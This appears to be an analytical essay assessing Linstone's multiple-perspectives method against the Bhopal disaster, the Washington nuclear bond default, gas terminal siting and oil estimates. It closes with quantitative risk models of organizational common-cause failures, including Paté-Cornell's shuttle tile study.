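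Three Union Carbide experts surveyed the plant in May 1982. They found leaking valves, a bad pressure gauge, and workers cleaning filters without slip blinds. Mokhiber's fiercely critical article, *Union Carbide and the Devestation of Bhopal* (1987), quotes their warning of "serious potential for sizeable releases of toxic materials". The works manager later said that the plant had made all the improvements, while union activists said it had made none. The plant may have made some of them, but workers were still washing pipes without slip blinds in December 1984.

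The withheld information is the factor most clearly linked to the number of deaths. Shortly after the leak, a company official told reporters that the gas was only an irritant, although according to the plant's own manual even limited exposure could kill. Doctors had no guidance on treatment. The police told people to run, and many who ran inhaled more gas. A wet cloth over the face would have protected people effectively, and Ayres and Rohatgi estimate that announcing this from a truck with a loudspeaker could have saved hundreds or thousands of lives.

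Government agencies also contributed. Peterson reports that the central government, which wanted India to make its own chemicals, refused in 1981 to let the company import MIC instead of producing it. In 1976 state planners classed the plant as "general industry", which allowed it to stay about two miles from the center of the old city rather than move to the district for hazardous industry, some 15 miles out. In April 1984 the state gave squatters beside the plant legal title to their plots. The state had 15 inspectors for 8,000 factories, and each was supposed to visit more than 400 a year by public transport.

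An organizational decision may also explain the large tanks. Edward Munoz, a former managing director of the Indian company, swore in 1985 that the company had wanted to keep only token amounts of MIC, preferably in small containers. He said Union Carbide's engineers in America had insisted on bulk storage. Munoz said this after the disaster, with lawsuits under way, so his account needs support from documents written at the time of the decision. If true, it is a good example of cross-cueing, because an engineering fault leads to a question about who had the power to overrule whom.

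### The brigadier and the control room

Linstone illustrates the personal perspective with a neighboring plant where nobody died. Its manager, a former brigadier in the Indian army, evacuated the workers efficiently when he learned of the leak. Linstone concludes that a well-trained leader matters.

Peterson gives a slightly different account of what seems to be the same event. A retired officer who ran a nearby plant personally asked the commander of an army engineer unit for help. The unit evacuated his workers at about 3 a.m. and then began taking local residents to hospitals. In this version, the manager's army contacts mattered at least as much as his training, and the evacuation came after most of the gas had escaped. To credit him with his workers' survival, an analyst would need to know how much gas reached the plant. The story is still useful for emergency planning because it shows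 that one telephone call to the right person could bring help the official system had not arranged.

Linstone's summary does not give the views of the people inside the Union Carbide plant, where a personal perspective could have explained more. The night crew worked with gauges that often gave false readings and leaks that usually proved minor. On most nights, their decision to distrust the pressure reading and wait until after tea would have done no harm, though it looks reckless now. Slip blinds were also dangerous, and in December 1981 a worker died after toxic liquid escaped while he was helping to remove one. An interviewer could have learned all this from the crew and asked them what might change it.

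### The three remedies

Bowonder and Linstone gave one example of a remedy from each perspective. The technical remedy was to separate the parts of the plant so that an accident in one could not spread to the others. Linstone calls this "safe-fail" design, since the designer assumes that something will fail and limits the damage. The proposal is sound, and an ordinary engineering review could have produced it. If Munoz was right, the Indian company had already suggested something similar.

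The organizational remedy was to adapt the system partly to the local culture, for instance by revising manuals to work in practice instead of just translating them literally. But the Bhopal crew already had a clear rule about slip blinds and lacked the maintenance staff to carry it out. A better manual would have helped only if its writers had checked what a shift of seven people could do.

The personal remedy was to give investigative reporters and whistle-blowers more protection. The brigadier's story does not support this proposal, but other facts do. In 1982 the company dismissed three union leaders after workers protested about safety, and protection might have kept them in the plant. It would have done less for Rajkumar Keswani, a local journalist who repeatedly published warnings about the factory, because the authorities ignored him rather than silencing him.

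Ayres and Rohatgi published their study in the same year as Bowonder and Linstone. They did not sort their material into T, O and P, but they covered the cost cutting, the 1982 survey, the secrecy, the overworked inspectors and Keswani's articles. The facts about organizations were clearly important at Bhopal, but careful investigators could find them without the multiple-perspectives method. The method is useful as a reminder to look for them, especially for a team that would otherwise study only the equipment.

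### Two fault trees of the same accident

Ashraf Labib, an engineer at the University of Portsmouth, ran workshops in which groups of master's students, most of them working engineers or managers, drew fault trees of the Bhopal disaster. The students heard a short account of the disaster and watched a video. Labib presents his revised versions of two of the trees in *Learning (and Unlearning) from Failures*.

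The smaller tree has five basic causes. In words, it says that the disaster happens if

At Bhopal, the method found this combination of conditions: (the scrubber **or** the water spray fails) **and** (the refrigeration is off **or** training is poor) **and** (the slip blinds are missing **or** training is poor).

Poor training satisfies both of the last two conditions by itself. That leaves four minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the disaster:

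- scrubber failure and poor training
- spray failure and poor training
- scrubber failure, no refrigeration and no slip blinds
- spray failure, no refrigeration and no slip blinds

Labib concludes that training deserves priority, because it affects two parts of the tree. The algebra is correct, but the tree does not represent the plant well. Managers switched off the refrigeration to save money, and better-trained operators could not have reversed that decision. The tree also implies that a working scrubber and a working spray would together have prevented the disaster, although neither could have handled so much gas.

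The larger tree has 24 basic causes under four headings: an ineffective workforce, weakened design, poor management decisions and poor maintenance. These include a poor safety culture, cuts in staff and the lack of an emergency plan, so a fault tree can contain organizational causes. The group argued over whether the four headings should meet at an OR gate or an AND gate. Labib advised using OR when designing a new plant, as the pessimistic choice, and AND when explaining a past accident, because all four had occurred.

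The choice of gate greatly changes the estimated chance of disaster. If each of the four conditions independently has a 10% chance of occurring, an OR gate gives a 34% chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴) and an AND gate gives 0.01% (0.1⁴). Labib's advice is hard to accept, because a gate is supposed to describe how the plant fails, which does not depend on whether the analyst is looking forward or back. All four conditions were present at Bhopal, but it doesn't follow that all four were necessary for the disaster.

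Unlike Bowonder and Linstone's account, a fault tree makes the analyst state how the causes combine, so others can find mistakes like these. But it leaves out much of the history, since a box labelled "Plant manning levels reduced" omits who cut the staff, why, and who objected. Much also depends on the analyst, even within the technical perspective. People given the same method and the same story produced these two very different trees.

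### Victims, company and government

Shrivastava, a management scholar from Bhopal, also says he uses multiple perspectives, but his are those of stakeholders, meaning anyone who influences the crisis or is affected by it. He concentrates on three stakeholders. The victims saw the disaster as the loss of relatives, health, income and community. Union Carbide saw a technological "incident" that threatened its finances and reputation. The Indian government saw a political disaster, in which it had to help the victims while deflecting attention from its own failure to protect them.

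This division brings in the people who suffered most, who hardly figure in Linstone's summary. It also extends the analysis to harm done after the night of the leak. In 1985 India passed a law that made the government the victims' sole legal representative, even though some victims were suing the government itself. Officials usually did not consult the victims about a settlement. Union Carbide paid $470 million in 1989, but the authorities did not begin distributing it until 1993.

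Analysing Bhopal through three stakeholders also leaves some things out. Shrivastava lists technical failures inside the plant, but none of the three stakeholders is responsible for judging which failures mattered. The plant's workers are not a separate stakeholder, although they had protested about safety and were the first to notice the leak. Individuals such as the brigadier have no obvious place either. Shrivastava treats the company as one party, although the relationship between its American and Indian managers is part of what needs explaining.

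Shrivastava holds that nobody can assign blame for an industrial crisis unambiguously, and that trying to do so gets in the way of understanding it. He is right that no single party caused Bhopal. But particular people decided to store MIC in bulk, turn off the refrigeration and leave the plant where it was, and an analyst can name those decisions without claiming that any one of them fully explains the disaster.

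### The sabotage dispute

Investigators agree that water set off the reaction but disagree about how it got into the tank. In March 1985 Union Carbide said the water's entry was hard to explain. *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that a worker might have connected a line to a water outlet instead of the nitrogen outlet beside it, but that the two had different labels and sizes. The company later blamed sabotage. In a 1988 conference paper, Ashok Kalelkar of Arthur D. Little, a consultancy Union Carbide had hired, argued that someone had almost certainly connected a hose directly to the tank.

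The consultants' best evidence was against the theory that the water came from the pipe washing. According to History Today's *Clearing the Fog*, the water would have had to climb 3.1 meters to reach tank 610, but with three drain valves open the hose could raise it by only 21 centimeters. The magazine replies that the water might have made the climb during a period when only two drains were flowing. A rough calculation gives a height of only about 47 centimeters with two drains and 1.9 meters with one, assuming that the total flow stayed the same, the drains were the same size, and the height rose with the square of the flow through each drain. Washing could explain the water only if the drains were even more blocked than that, which they may have been, since the worker doing the washing had reported a blockage.

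This makes a direct connection more likely but does not show that anyone meant harm. Loss Prevention Bulletin describes an alternative from Kenneth Bloch, a reliability engineer. For two days the crew had been unable to build the pressure they needed to move MIC out of tank 610. Bloch suggests that they tried to wash solid deposits out of a valve directly above the tank, and that the single closed valve they relied on to keep the water out leaked. Nobody has confirmed this, and the exact route of the water may never be known. Bloch's explanation is still more convincing than sabotage, because it gives the workers an ordinary reason to bring a hose to the tank and fits the way they had cleaned other valves.

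Some of the arguments against sabotage are weaker. In the Los Angeles Times article *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*, one critic asked why a saboteur would know more than the company's own engineers. But in the version Labib mentions, a disgruntled worker wanted only to ruin a batch, which would take no special knowledge. ETUI-REHS, a European trade-union institute, repeats a *New Scientist* report that internal documents show Union Carbide cut corners in the plant's design. This contradicts the company's claim that the design was not at fault, but it does not rule out sabotage.

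Union Carbide and the Indian authorities both had something to gain from how the leak was explained. A finding of sabotage would have shifted the blame from Union Carbide to one employee. The state government closed down a judge's inquiry in December 1985. *India Today* reported that government lawyers feared its findings would reduce the compensation, since the inquiry might blame the government as well as the company. An organizational perspective is therefore useful for understanding the investigations as well as the accident. Regardless of who let the water in, the company's investigation and the Indian government's both found that the refrigeration system had no coolant, the flare did not work, the scrubber was idle and the water sprays were ineffective.

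### Who knew what before the leak

Bowonder and Linstone already knew the outcome when they analyzed Bhopal. So did Shrivastava, who called the disaster predictable and preventable. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Times (1987) observed that he had "the comfortable advantage of hindsight." After a disaster, it is easy to pick out the warnings that came true. A fairer test uses only what people knew before December 1984 and identifies who knew it.

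| Information | Date | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking valves, missing slip blinds and a bad gauge | May 1982 | Union Carbide's experts and the managers at Bhopal |
| Repeated leaks and injuries, including a death | 1981–1984 | Workers and managers, and in some cases the state factory inspector |
| A journalist's warnings about the plant | Before the leak | The local public and officials |
| Refrigeration switched off | From June 1984 | Plant managers and crews |
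| Risk of a runaway reaction in an MIC tank at the sister plant in West Virginia | About September 1984 | Union Carbide in America |
| Tank 610 not holding pressure | 30 November–1 December 1984 | The shift crews |

Most of the organizational account passes this test. The survey, the staff cuts and the idle equipment all predated the leak. Munoz's account of the storage dispute is weaker evidence because he gave it afterwards. The brigadier's part fails the test because nobody could have known in advance that he would be the one to act.

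The information was also scattered. The experts' report was confidential, and the state's labor minister denied having seen a separate report that the state had commissioned on the plant after an earlier accident. This is a good argument for Linstone's interviews. A team that talked to the union, the journalist, the managers and the night crew could have put together a fuller account than any of them had alone. But the company would have had to let the team in, and someone with authority would have had to act on its findings.

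### Plants that did not fail

A list of warnings that preceded one disaster does not show how often similar warnings occur without one. Elsewhere in his chapter, in United Nations University's *Recovery of the government*, Shrivastava proposes organizational signs of danger, including indiscriminate cost cutting, lapsed maintenance and frequent minor incidents. These are plausible, but many companies that never have a disaster also cut costs and postpone repairs.

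Some evidence suggests that Bhopal did not stand out from other factories. Ayres and Rohatgi report that the inspectors regarded it as a model of safety compared with some others, because it had had only one fatal accident in recent years. This may have been the wrong measure, since a plant can have few deaths and still be close to a catastrophe. But if other factories were run worse and did not fail, bad management alone cannot explain why Bhopal did.

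*Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents* quotes an expert who counted 17 American accidents that each released an amount of toxic gas equivalent to Bhopal's, and who said that only the direction of the wind had prevented another Bhopal. If the count is right, weather and the location of housing may decide whether a release becomes a disaster. But the count includes only plants that leaked, so we can't tell from it how many badly run plants never leak.

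If 400 of the state's 8,000 factories showed all of Shrivastava's signs and one of them was heading for a disaster, an inspector who closed all 400 would prevent it but would also close 399 safe ones. Applying the technical perspective would shorten the list considerably, because few of those factories can have stored tens of tonnes of a lethal gas beside a crowded neighborhood. Bowonder and Linstone studied only the plant that failed, so to learn whether the organizational signs add anything after that, researchers would have to compare chemical plants with similar hazards, including those that ran for years without a serious leak.

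## What did the method find in energy planning?

Most of Linstone's energy examples concern forecasts and estimates, which are easier to check than explanations of accidents because the true figure often becomes known later. His main case is a forecast of electricity demand in the U.S. Pacific Northwest. Publicly owned utilities relied on such forecasts when they began building five nuclear plants in the 1970s, of which they finished one.

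### Five nuclear plants

The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sells electricity from the region's dams to local utilities. In a 1987 study that Linstone summarizes, Sapp used multiple perspectives to examine how Bonneville forecast demand. Until the late 1970s, all the region's utilities accepted that demand would grow by about 5% a year. They assumed that the boom of the 1960s and early 1970s would continue and that customers would not change their behavior, so they expected major shortages by the mid-1980s.

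The growth rate greatly affects demand over a long period. In 25 years, demand grows 3.4-fold at 5% a year (1.05²⁵) but only 1.45-fold at 1.5%. The region used roughly 15,000 average megawatts around 1980 (an average megawatt is one megawatt supplied continuously for a year), so demand would reach about 51,000 at the higher rate and about 22,000 at the lower one. The difference is about what 34 of the new nuclear plants would have produced.

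A group of utilities had formed the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS, or the Supply System) to build plants too large for any one of them. The Governors' WPPSS Advisory Panel (1983) reported to the governors of Washington and Oregon that the region's utilities had projected in 1968 that they would need 20 large new thermal plants by 1990. The Supply System took on five. Their estimated cost rose from $6.67 billion to about $24 billion, and demand forecasts fell sharply in 1981.

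The Supply System abandoned plants 4 and 5 in January 1982, when they were less than a fifth built. It also mothballed plants 1 and 3, while plant 2 began operating in 1984, according to The Bond Buyer's timeline *WPPSS*. In 1983 the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. The Los Angeles Times' *WPPSS Settlement OKd* (1992) reported a settlement of about $800 million, or 36 cents on the dollar, but The Bond Buyer says investors got back only about 10 cents.

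The forecast only partly explains the default. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, investigated the bond sales, and its *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988) attributes the default to court rulings. Eighty-eight utilities had promised to pay for plants 4 and 5 even if the plants were never finished, and the courts held that the utilities had no authority to make that promise. Overestimated demand and rising costs led the Supply System to give up the plants, and the legal mistake left investors, instead of the utilities' customers, with much of the loss.

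### The forecasters and the administrators

At the organizational level, Sapp found that the forecasts depended on who made them. Bonneville's forecasters were economists who favored complex econometric models, which use past data to estimate how demand depends on things like prices and incomes. They examined the economics closely but accepted other assumptions without question, including that no major social or political change would occur for 25 years. As a result, recent trends dominated their long-term projections.

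The SEC's evidence complicates this account. The forecasts that the Supply System showed to investors came from a regional committee of utilities, which added up its members' own forecasts. According to the SEC, the committee checked the figures only for arithmetical errors. Many small utilities had no written guidance except a 1965 manual. Some ignored the effect of higher prices on demand. If a company was considering several sites for one factory, each local utility might include the factory's full demand in its forecast. Financial History (2022) likewise describes the committee's work as naive collection, without rigorous econometric modeling.

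Sapp may therefore have described Bonneville's own forecasting correctly but not explained the forecasts behind the plants. Those forecasts used too little economics. A competent technical reviewer could have removed the double counting and accounted for prices without interviewing anyone about their profession. Two outside groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, produced lower forecasts at the time.

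From the personal perspective, Sapp found that the first of three successive heads of Bonneville saw the expected shortage as a technical problem, the second as a political one and the third as a business one. Linstone says that these views lead to different solutions, but he doesn't report what each administrator did, so the example shows only a difference in outlook.

The SEC describes a decision that could have tested the idea. Bonneville sent the utilities a "letter of insufficiency", warning that it could not promise to meet their growing needs after 1983. The letter put pressure on them to join plants 4 and 5. But Bonneville could not legally allocate its future power until it had completed an environmental study, and other customers also had claims on the supply, so a different administrator might have had to send much the same letter.

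The financial arrangements seem to matter more than anyone's outlook. Bonneville had taken on the risk of cost overruns for plants 1 and 2 and most of plant 3. The utilities carried nearly all the risk for plants 4 and 5, but many of them expected the rest of the region to share the cost eventually. The Supply System was also paying the interest by selling more bonds, so in 1981 the utilities' customers had not yet paid higher rates for these two plants. Almost nobody had an immediate financial reason to challenge the forecast. Seattle and Eugene still declined to join, so it was possible to resist the pressure. A model of electricity demand would leave out these arrangements because they concern who pays when the forecast is wrong.

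### Warnings that managers already had

In 1974 the utilities forecast that the region would use 18,257 average megawatts in 1980–81. It used 14,830, so the forecast was 23% too high. The error was about twice the expected output of plants 4 and 5 together. Even the forecasts made in 1979, 1980 and 1981 for the following year were too high, by 6%, 10% and 7%.

In 1979 Bonneville's own staff compared ten years of forecasts with actual use and proposed several ways to correct the forecasts. They presented the study to the agency's power manager, who did not make an adjustment. The staff repeated the study in 1980, and early in 1981 Bonneville cut its part of the regional forecast by 6.88%. By then the Supply System had been selling bonds for four years to finance plants 4 and 5.

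The costs followed a similar course. Supply System analysts calculated that the 1980 budgets had only a 20% chance of covering the completion of all five plants. That November, the staff re-estimated the total over a week and found that it had risen by a further $4.4 billion. The managing director rejected their method and announced an increase of $1.38 billion, which covered a strike, some accidents and a few other known items. The head of budget reviews had given him a reason to do so by saying that he had most confidence in the narrower figures. But the sales document for the next bonds omitted the larger estimate, and one person at the meeting later testified that the director had threatened to fire anyone who disclosed its contents early. Six months later the budget rose to $7.8 billion above the 1980 figure, so even the rejected estimate had been too low.

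The SEC closed its investigation without taking enforcement action, partly because it found responsibility hard to assign. Still, this episode supports Linstone's argument better than anything he reports from Sapp. Technical analysts had detected both problems, and better calculations would have helped little while managers could delay using them or set them aside. An analyst studying the organization could have asked who received the estimates, who could reject them, and how a higher figure would affect the next bond sale. As at Bhopal, though, investigators uncovered the facts without Linstone's method.

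### Ascher on core assumptions

Linstone takes his general explanation for failures like this one from the political scientist William Ascher, whose 1978 book examined the accuracy of academic, government and industry forecasts of population, energy and economic trends. Ascher found that a forecast's accuracy depended most on its core assumptions, the few beliefs about the world on which the rest of the forecast rests, and much less on the sophistication of its model. In Linstone's summary, a rough calculation with good assumptions is better than an elaborate computer model with obsolete ones. For example, early estimates of the world's oil were wrong because forecasters assumed that extraction methods would not improve significantly.

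Ascher calls relying on old assumptions after conditions have changed "assumption drag". The 5% growth rate is a clear example, because utilities kept planning for boom-year growth although actual demand grew by only about 0.9% a year between 1978–79 and 1981–82.

Crediting the best forecast to the best assumptions risks being circular, because an assumption of 1% growth looks good once growth has turned out to be 1%. A planner needs to know which assumptions are bad while there is still time to change course. Linstone suggests that multiple perspectives can reveal bad assumptions. This is plausible, because an outsider might question a belief that all the economists in an office share. But Ascher reached his own conclusion in a technical way, by comparing forecasts with outcomes, and Bonneville's staff did the same on a smaller scale.

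Technical analysts can also test a plan against several growth rates to see how much its results depend on the rate. Including 1.5% takes imagination when everyone around them believes in 5%, but interviews with people outside the utilities might prompt them to consider it.

Another response is to make the plan less dependent on any forecast. A builder who must commit ten years ahead will need 40% more capacity if demand grows at 5% a year than if it grows at 1.5%. If the builder can commit two years ahead instead, the difference is 7%. Linstone reports that by 1988 Southern California Edison, a large utility, was considering only additions it could complete within two years. Engineers and economists could have drawn this sensible lesson from the nuclear plants on their own.

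### Gas terminals in four countries

Linstone also draws on *Risk Analysis and Decision Processes* (Kunreuther, Linnerooth and colleagues, 1983), which compared decisions about liquefied gas terminals in West Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. The technical question was how dangerous a terminal would be. Chilling natural gas to −161.5°C turns it into a liquid with about one six-hundredth of its original volume, which makes it practical to ship. If a tank ruptures, the liquid evaporates and can form a cloud that drifts over a town and ignites. An early storage tank in Cleveland, Ohio, failed in this way after three years of service and killed 120 people.

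The researchers held a workshop in 1980 with people from government, industry, universities and citizens' groups. They then interviewed representatives of the parties in each dispute, read their technical documents, and reconstructed what each party wanted and how its views changed. They did the interviews without a fixed theory of how the decisions worked, and put the four histories into a common framework afterwards.

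| Country | Proposal | Decision | Position by 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Import terminal at Wilhelmshaven | Conditional approval in 1979 | Not built, because Algeria canceled the gas contract |
| Netherlands | Import terminal at Rotterdam or Eemshaven | Eemshaven approved in 1978 | Not built, for the same reason |
| Britain | Export terminal at Braefoot Bay, Scotland | Approved in 1979 | Under construction |
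| United States | Import terminal at one of three sites in California | No site cleared all the authorities | Application withdrawn |

The parties often used risk estimates as arguments. The clearest case is the dispute over Oxnard, one of the Californian sites. *The Role of Risk Assessment in Facility Siting* (Lathrop, 1980) describes two analyses, one by the gas company's consultants and one by federal staff, that both rated the risk extremely low or negligible. The city then hired its own consultants, who calculated about 5.7 expected deaths a year. The gas company's figure was about 380 times lower, equivalent to one death every 67 years. The city's consultants had taken some of their assumptions and model results from the earlier studies.

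They also described several worst cases, in which a flammable cloud covered as many as 70,000 people, without estimating how likely these were. The descriptions stirred up more opposition than the calculations did. In September 1977 California passed a law that excluded Oxnard, although Lathrop acknowledges that it might have passed anyway. He doesn't attribute the residents' reaction simply to ignorance of probability. They might have dreaded living near a possible disaster that someone had vividly described, or doubted that analysts could estimate such small chances. That doubt seems reasonable, since two sets of experts differed by a factor of 380.

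A better technical analysis could have explained much of this gap. The two teams could have exchanged models, changed one assumption at a time, and reported which ones caused the difference. They could also have compared the terminal with the alternatives. Without the gas, power plants might burn dirtier fuels, and the resulting deaths from air pollution would be scattered and hard to trace. But better numbers would not have settled whether it was fair to put one town in danger for the benefit of the whole state.

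In the Netherlands, all the main parties used the same government-sponsored risk study but disagreed about where to build. The government judged both sites acceptable and chose Eemshaven largely because it hoped to bring jobs to that region. Some local authorities around Rotterdam considered the danger there unacceptable.

Local economies help explain why similar hazards led to different decisions. The Scottish terminal was planned for a depressed former coal-mining area, where many people wanted the work. California was prosperous and had other ways to develop its coast. National institutions also differed, in that British and Dutch officials relied more on discussion and consensus, while the German and American procedures set the parties against each other. In her foreword to the study, the anthropologist Mary Douglas suggests that adversarial procedures tend to end in refusal.

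The four cases give little support to that suggestion. West Germany had an adversarial procedure and approved its terminal, so the pattern rests on California alone. Even there, the companies gave a technical reason for withdrawing, saying that the estimated need for gas had changed. The hazards also differed, since the Scottish terminal was for exporting petroleum gas from the North Sea and the others were for importing natural gas. With four cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can isolate the effect of institutions.

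The organizational findings are still useful to someone planning a terminal, because they identify who can block it, what each party hopes to gain, and the order in which the authorities will take up the questions. A fault tree for a gas tank would include none of this. But the researchers worked backwards from decisions they already knew about, so their study doesn't show that they could have predicted the next one.

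### How much oil was left?

In 1908 the US Geological Survey estimated that the country had between 10 and 24.5 billion barrels of oil in total and would run out between 1935 and 1943. Industry and conservationists each used the estimate to support the policy they already favored. Linstone takes this history from Aaron Wildavsky and Ellen Tenenbaum's 1981 study of oil and gas estimates. They found that, outside the two world wars, each side habitually accused the other of manipulating the figures. The table shows which estimates each group tended to favor, and why.

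| Group | When prices are high | When prices are low |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | High estimates, because high prices will bring new supplies | Low estimates, because new supplies need higher prices |
| Consumers | Low estimates, because oil is no longer the solution | High estimates, because prices need not rise |
| Conservationists | Low estimates, because high prices encourage overproduction | Low estimates, because low prices encourage waste |

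Linstone concludes that the forecasts served policies people had already chosen, so more accurate forecasts would make only a marginal difference. The table supports the first claim better than the second. If a group changes its estimate whenever the price changes, without new evidence about the oil, an analyst has good reason to suspect self-interest.

But an honest estimate of recoverable oil should rise with the price, because companies can afford to extract oil from difficult places when they can sell it for more. A disinterested geologist might therefore produce the same pattern as the industry. The consumers' pattern is the opposite, which is harder to justify on technical grounds. To tell bias from sound reasoning, an analyst needs the organizational perspective to identify whose estimates might be biased and the technical one to check whether they are.

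Accuracy also mattered more than Linstone allows. The forecast that the United States would run out of oil by 1943 was wrong, and planning around it would have been an expensive mistake. Ascher observed that early petroleum forecasters erred partly by assuming that extraction would not improve, an assumption engineers were best placed to question.

### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island raised questions about the role of organizations in another part of energy planning, nuclear safety. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. In a passage Linstone quotes, the commission concluded that "the fundamental problems are people-related problems and not equipment problems". It found faults with the operators, the management of the key organization, and the agency responsible for nuclear plant safety.

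Technical analysts could have anticipated the commission's findings about operators, and in WASH-1400 they had already done so in part. Better data on operator training and a fuller list of possible mistakes would have improved the estimate. The commission's criticism of the regulator is harder to include in a reactor's fault tree, because the regulator decides what operators must learn and which warnings the industry must act on.

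Kunreuther and Ley's overview of a 1981 conference on risk, in *The Risk Analysis Controversy* (1982), summarizes research by Roger Kasperson and Arnold Gray on how institutions responded to the accident. The commission had recommended substantial changes to the NRC's organization, but the agency was anxious to keep things as they were, whereas the utilities that ran the reactors used the accident as an opportunity to change their operations. The NRC did move its research toward smaller, more likely accidents, and it introduced new rules about how many people could live near a plant. It therefore revised its technical work and its demands on others but resisted changes to its own organization.

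## Can organizational causes be measured and built into the technical analysis?

An engineer could accept that organizations contributed to the disaster at Bhopal, the accident at Three Mile Island and the failure of Washington's nuclear program, and still reject Linstone's remedy. If management affects how often safeguards fail, analysts could estimate the effect and add it to the tree, which would give them one calculation instead of three perspectives that nobody knows how to weigh. Researchers have been trying to do this since about 1990.

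### Four safeguards with a common cause

Take an invented plant with four safeguards, any one of which can prevent an accident. The plant is well kept 90% of the time, and each safeguard is then out of order 1% of the time. For the other 10% of the time the plant is run down because managers have cut maintenance, and each safeguard is out of order 80% of the time. Over a long period, an inspector would find any given safeguard out of order on

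0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089,

or 8.9% of visits. An analyst who assumes that the safeguards fail independently raises this figure to the fourth power:

P(all four out) = (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8)⁴ = 0.089⁴ ≈ 0.00006.

That is about 6 in 100,000. But the safeguards have a common cause of failure, the cut in maintenance. The analyst should therefore calculate the probability separately for each condition of the plant, and only then take the average:

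P(all four out) = 0.9 × 0.01⁴ + 0.1 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.04.

The answer is now about 4 in 100, roughly 650 times higher, although each safeguard's record is the same. Almost all the risk comes from the periods when the plant is run down.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) gives the general rule that the probability of two events both happening is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. In the example, an inspector who finds one safeguard out of order can infer that the plant is probably run down, so the probability that the next safeguard is also out of order rises from 8.9% to 72%.

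Treating the failures as independent also leads to the wrong remedy. A fifth safeguard would reduce the probability of a total failure only from 4.1% to 3.3%, whereas halving the time the plant spends run down would reduce it to 2%. If the failures were independent, the fifth safeguard would make a total failure 11 times less likely. Bhopal's refrigeration, scrubber and flare were all out of use on the same night, at a plant that was cutting costs.

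Engineers have long allowed for physical common causes such as floods and earthquakes, and the same mathematics would work for bad management. The numbers are harder to find, because few companies keep records of when they were badly managed the way seismologists keep records of earthquakes. The result depends on those numbers. If the plant were run down 1% of the time instead of 10%, the estimated probability would be 4 in 1,000. If each safeguard were out 50% of the time in a run-down plant instead of 80%, it would be 6 in 1,000.

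### From managers to failure rates

Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, has done much of the work on estimating such numbers. In *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety* (1990), she argued that engineers look for technical solutions to organizational errors partly because of how they analyze failures. She estimated how often such errors occur in the design of steel-frame offshore oil platforms and how much they weaken the structure. She estimated that improving the design review could make a platform substantially more reliable, at about one hundredth of the cost of adding enough steel to do the same. She called such estimates coarse, but even if this one were wrong by a factor of ten, improving the review would still be much cheaper.

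*The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) turned the approach into a general method. SAM stands for system, actions and management. The analyst starts with an ordinary technical analysis of how the system could fail, then identifies what operators and maintenance workers do that changes the probability of each failure. Finally, the analyst examines how management affects those actions through hiring, training, pay, deadlines and budgets. Management influences actions, which in turn affect the system, but the analyst works backward from the system so that the model includes only management decisions that could contribute to an accident.

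One of Paté-Cornell's examples is an oil tanker that loses its engine and drifts onto rocks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crew maintains the engine properly before 90% of voyages on a normal budget, but only 60% on a tight one. The engine fails on one voyage in 1,000 after proper maintenance and one in 100 after poor maintenance. The probability of engine failure is then

- normal budget: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019
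- tight budget: 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0046.

The tight budget makes engine failure about 2.4 times as likely. A manager could compare that increase with the money saved.

She and her colleagues applied the same reasoning to anesthesia, where about one operation in 10,000 led to death or brain damage. They attributed more of the risk to ordinary problems such as distraction and incompetence than to drug and alcohol abuse by anesthetists, which worried the hospitals most. They estimated that formally recertifying practitioners would reduce the risk by 23% to 29%, yearly simulator training by 16%, closer supervision of trainees by 14%, and shorter hours by 6%.

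These figures were calculated from a model, not measured in hospitals that had made the changes. The figure for simulators assumes that the training works. Where statistics were lacking, the researchers relied on conversations with anesthetists, surgeons and nurses, and found the nurses particularly helpful. Linstone would recognize these conversations as part of his own method, but Paté-Cornell's team also used them to estimate probabilities, so it could rank the remedies, which Linstone could not do.

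### The shuttle's tiles

NASA approached Paté-Cornell after the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986. According to Ruvinsky (2003), in *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality*, she chose to study the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles instead of the rocket seals that had failed because she expected NASA to work hard on the seals anyway. She and her student Paul Fischbeck divided the shuttle's surface into zones. For each zone, they estimated the chance that a tile would come off, that its neighbors would follow, that hot gas would burn through the skin during reentry, and that the heat would destroy something vital underneath.

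*Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994) puts the risk of losing a shuttle because of its tiles at about one in 1,000 flights, roughly a tenth of the total risk. It reports that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of this risk, and that some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas. Inspecting the most critical tiles and reinforcing the insulation on the fuel tank and boosters, which could break off and hit them, might remove about 70% of the tile risk.

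The remedy involved two organizations. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) notes that the Kennedy Space Center looked after the tiles, while the Marshall Space Flight Center was responsible for the tank. Kennedy used the researchers' map to decide which tiles to inspect first. But the tank kept shedding foam, and in 2003 a piece struck the shuttle Columbia during launch. Columbia broke up on reentry, killing its crew of seven.

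Paté-Cornell's study identified the right danger 12 years in advance, including the part that crossed an organizational boundary. One accident can't confirm its estimate of one in 1,000, and she said the study was not a prediction. Still, it is strong evidence that technical analysts can find organizational causes, and weaker evidence that putting a number on the risk leads an organization to deal with them, although the foam was also a hard engineering problem.

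NASA's organization affected the calculations too. Before Challenger, the agency required analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data. Without a formal analysis, those experts put the chance of a booster failure at one in 100,000 flights. Early studies put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in several thousand, while a 1995 analysis put it between one in 230 and one in 76. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

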